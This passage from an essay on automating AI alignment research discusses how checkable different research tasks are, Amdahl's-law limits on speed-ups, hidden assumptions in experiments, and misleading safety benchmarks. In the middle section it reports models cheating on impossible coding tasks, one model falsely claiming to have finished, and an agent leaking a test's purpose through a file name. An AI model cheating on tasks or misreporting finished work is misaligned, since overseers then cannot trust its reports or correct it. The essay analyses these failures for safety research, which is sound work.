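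The combined explanation also accounts for differences within experimental work, such as why machines mastered measuring a track before recognising an interesting event. Physicists could define a correct measurement, but they couldn't say in advance what every interesting event would look like. "Experiment before theory" doesn't explain this order, because both tasks are parts of an experiment. The combined explanation also fits Lenat's program AM. Lenat had no definition of a good concept and no independent test for one, and people still disagree about what AM did.

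But a task that people can specify and check may still take a long time to automate. Mathematicians had an exact statement of the four-colour theorem in 1852 but did not prove it until 1976. One obstacle was the huge number of cases to check, an example of the limit that Musslick and colleagues call computational complexity. Growing a protein crystal also had a clear goal and an obvious sign of success, but it was slow because the physical work was difficult.

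The explanation is also more about when people can trust a machine's work than about when a machine can produce it. A machine can produce work that nobody knows how to check, as AM did and as language models do whenever they are asked for a philosophical argument. Where checks are weak, the long delay may come after machines first produce the work and before people have good reason to rely on it.

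### How much 13 cases can support

The cases are not independent. AlphaFold used sequences from automated DNA sequencers and structures that crystallographers had calculated on computers. Counting every row as separate evidence would overstate the support for any explanation.

The table also lists only work that machines attempted. A feature shared by all 13 cases means little unless the work that stayed with people lacked it. Film scanning and the search for FTO's mechanism are useful comparisons for this reason, but they are only two examples, and they seemed relevant because of how they turned out.

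With enough possible explanations, one is likely to fit by luck. Suppose five irrelevant features each have an even chance of seeming to fit any given case. Each feature then has about a 4.6% chance of fitting at least ten of the 13 cases, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 21%. Overlap between the cases would make a lucky fit even more likely.

The order also depends on when the table starts and what counts as automating formal work. Mechanical calculators were on sale before Stevens built his filter washer in 1875, so a table that began earlier would put formal work first. A table that counted only original proofs of famous problems would put it last. The history is therefore reasonable evidence that checking matters, but weak evidence for any exact order.

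### Software experiments and general models

Alignment experiments need no robots, and Carlsmith adds that they often need less computing than capabilities research. The computing advantage might not hold if researchers had to train large models from scratch in many different ways to find out whether some training methods produce deceptive models.

In chemistry and biology, someone had to invent a pump or a robot arm before a machine could do the experiment, whereas a proof program needed only a computer. Alignment experiments that run in software also avoid this hardware delay, which should speed them up. But that doesn't make conceptual research easier to judge, so the gap between experiments and conceptual research could be wider in alignment than in other fields.

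The other big difference could narrow the gap. Past machines each did one step of research. Improving the AutoAnalyzer did not help AM form concepts, so decades could pass between progress on one step and on another. A single language model can now search the literature, propose a hypothesis, write the code, analyse the results and criticise the conclusion. When developers improve the model, several of these abilities may improve at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people drove every step of AI development for most of its history, and that the company now delegates a growing share of the work to AI.

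This also weakens the claim that machines are always confined to variables people have chosen. Musslick and colleagues found that the closed loops built by 2024 worked within spaces of experiments and models that people had laid out. But they thought language models could suggest new experimental variables, with some risk of repeating ideas scientists already had.

The gaps of 20 or 50 years between past machines are therefore a poor guide to the length of any gap in alignment research. That gap might last months. It is harder to say whether there will be a gap at all. A general model may still be better at some tasks than others. In the 2026 trials, Claude Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score to improve and poorly on open-ended questions.

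Much depends on whether training on checkable tasks also makes models good at tasks that are hard to check. Some people expect it to, and point out that models already write well, although good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train for it directly. That would not work for tasks on which people's judgement is unreliable. Carlsmith thinks general abilities could eventually carry over, but that this might require much more powerful systems, which would be more dangerous to use.

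### Assumptions nobody notices

Empirical alignment research may be in a less comfortable position than all this suggests. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than the essay's categories imply. The reader had wanted to know how quickly cells reabsorb the chemicals that neurons release as signals, and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten.

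The reader thought the shorter figure rested on a mistaken assumption. The experimenters had measured how long a chemical took to clear the gap between two cells, and assumed that most of it was reabsorbed. If most of it drifted away instead, they had timed diffusion rather than reabsorption. Someone who trusted only experiments might repeat both measurements, get the same answers and conclude that biology is messy. The reader expected some alignment experiments to rest on similar mistaken assumptions.

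Carlsmith agreed that noticing the assumption takes conceptual thought. But he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skills it requires. Once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, experimenters can probably test that. The same was true of the two laboratories with different IC50s.

The reader answered that people can check a hidden assumption if an AI points it out, but can't verify an AI's report that a paper has none. Training an AI to find mistakes that people can confirm might leave it unable to find others, and nobody would know how many it missed. Carlsmith replied that this difficulty extends beyond alignment. An AI that misses such mistakes would also be bad at finding better ways to train models, so companies have a strong incentive to fix the problem. The reader roughly agreed, but thought the fix might require methods very different from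 today's.

Researchers could at least compare AI with people. They could collect old papers whose hidden assumptions came to light later, make sure the AI had not seen the corrections, and count how many of the assumptions it found. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would be weaker evidence because the test could include only assumptions that somebody eventually noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to catch than mistakes in human research. Training a model to win people's approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default,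 and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these fairly easily, but that may not last as agents take on harder work.

People can also make mistakes when they combine good studies. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Papers written by copies of the same AI are particularly likely to share assumptions.

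In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

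This argument is strongest for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Developers can make mistakes about weaker models and learn from them, and most research today is on such models. Alignment researchers may therefore have good checks now and lose them as AI becomes more dangerous. This problem did not arise for most of the machines in the table. For example, a glucose solution of known strength could check a faster AutoAnalyzer just as well as a slower one. The nearest parallel is drug discovery, where Scannell and Bosley think successful drugs pushed researchers towards diseases for which their tests were worse.

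### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

If agents run the experiments while people choose the measures and judge the results, the human part limits how much faster research can go. Suppose a share s of research time becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about using many processors at once. If a project takes 80 days of execution and 20 days of human judgement, making execution ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 8 + 20 = 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the 20 days of judgement would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

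| Share of time made faster | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Automating a small share of the work speeds up the whole only slightly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on computer hardware design, gives an example in which AI makes a fifth of the work 20 times as fast, but the whole becomes only 1.235 times as fast.

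In the 100-day project, human judgement grows from 20% of the time to 71%. Halving the remaining human work would then save ten days, while making execution instantaneous would save only eight. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of AI research, in which tasks that only people can do make up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine the rate of progress.

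*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a fixed division between the two kinds of work. In practice, automation can add work for people. Musslick and colleagues mention a system that could produce a machine-learning paper for about $15 of computing, and worry that reviewers would be overwhelmed. If checking the agents' code and results added ten days to the example, the project would take 38 days and the speed-up would drop to 2.6.

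Automation can also reduce the human work a project needs, because researchers can sometimes run extra experiments instead of using judgement. Suppose ten of the 20 human days are spent deciding which of three ideas to try. If execution were ten times faster, skipping the decision and trying all three would take 3 × 8 + 10 = 34 days, which is longer than the 8 + 20 = 28 days needed to decide first and try one. If execution were 100 times faster, trying all three would take only 3 × 0.8 + 10 = 12.4 days, and research would go about eight times as fast as it did before automation. This exceeds the supposed limit of five, which assumed the project would still need all 20 human days.

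Some evidence supports this approach. Musslick and colleagues cite simulations in which choosing experiments at random worked better than using a theory to choose them, since the theory could be wrong. But researchers who try all three ideas still need a way to tell which one worked. Better judgement can also reduce the number of experiments needed, as *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out. An AI that is exceptionally good at choosing experiments might make up for slow execution, although the slowest step could still hold back the whole process.

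People may also use extra speed to do more instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the same formula to people working with AI, attributes this point to the computer scientist John Gustafson. In drug screening, for example, testing a million compounds would have taken 24 years at Pfizer's original rate of 800 a week. No company would have spent that long on a screen, so the robots allowed companies to run screens they would otherwise never have attempted. Drug development still took more than a decade.

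The share s is also uncertain. Nobody has good figures for how alignment researchers divide their time, and the steps overlap, since people can think about one experiment while another runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two parts of AI research that tests of agents tend to miss: handling ambiguous goals, and waiting a long time to learn whether a change improved a model. Both might slow alignment research even if agents could write and run every experiment.

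### Safety benchmarks

Agents make it easy to test many alignment methods, as robots did for compounds, so safety benchmarks can fail in the same way as assays. If a developer tries a thousand training methods and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected gain in real safety is proportional to the correlation between score and safety. When that correlation is low, thousands of further attempts add very little. The developer would do better to check whether models that score well also behave well on longer and less familiar tasks, and to improve the benchmark if they don't. Drug companies learn from clinical trials when an assay's results don't carry over to patients, but the developer of a sufficiently dangerous AI system might not find out that its benchmark score was misleading until after releasing it.
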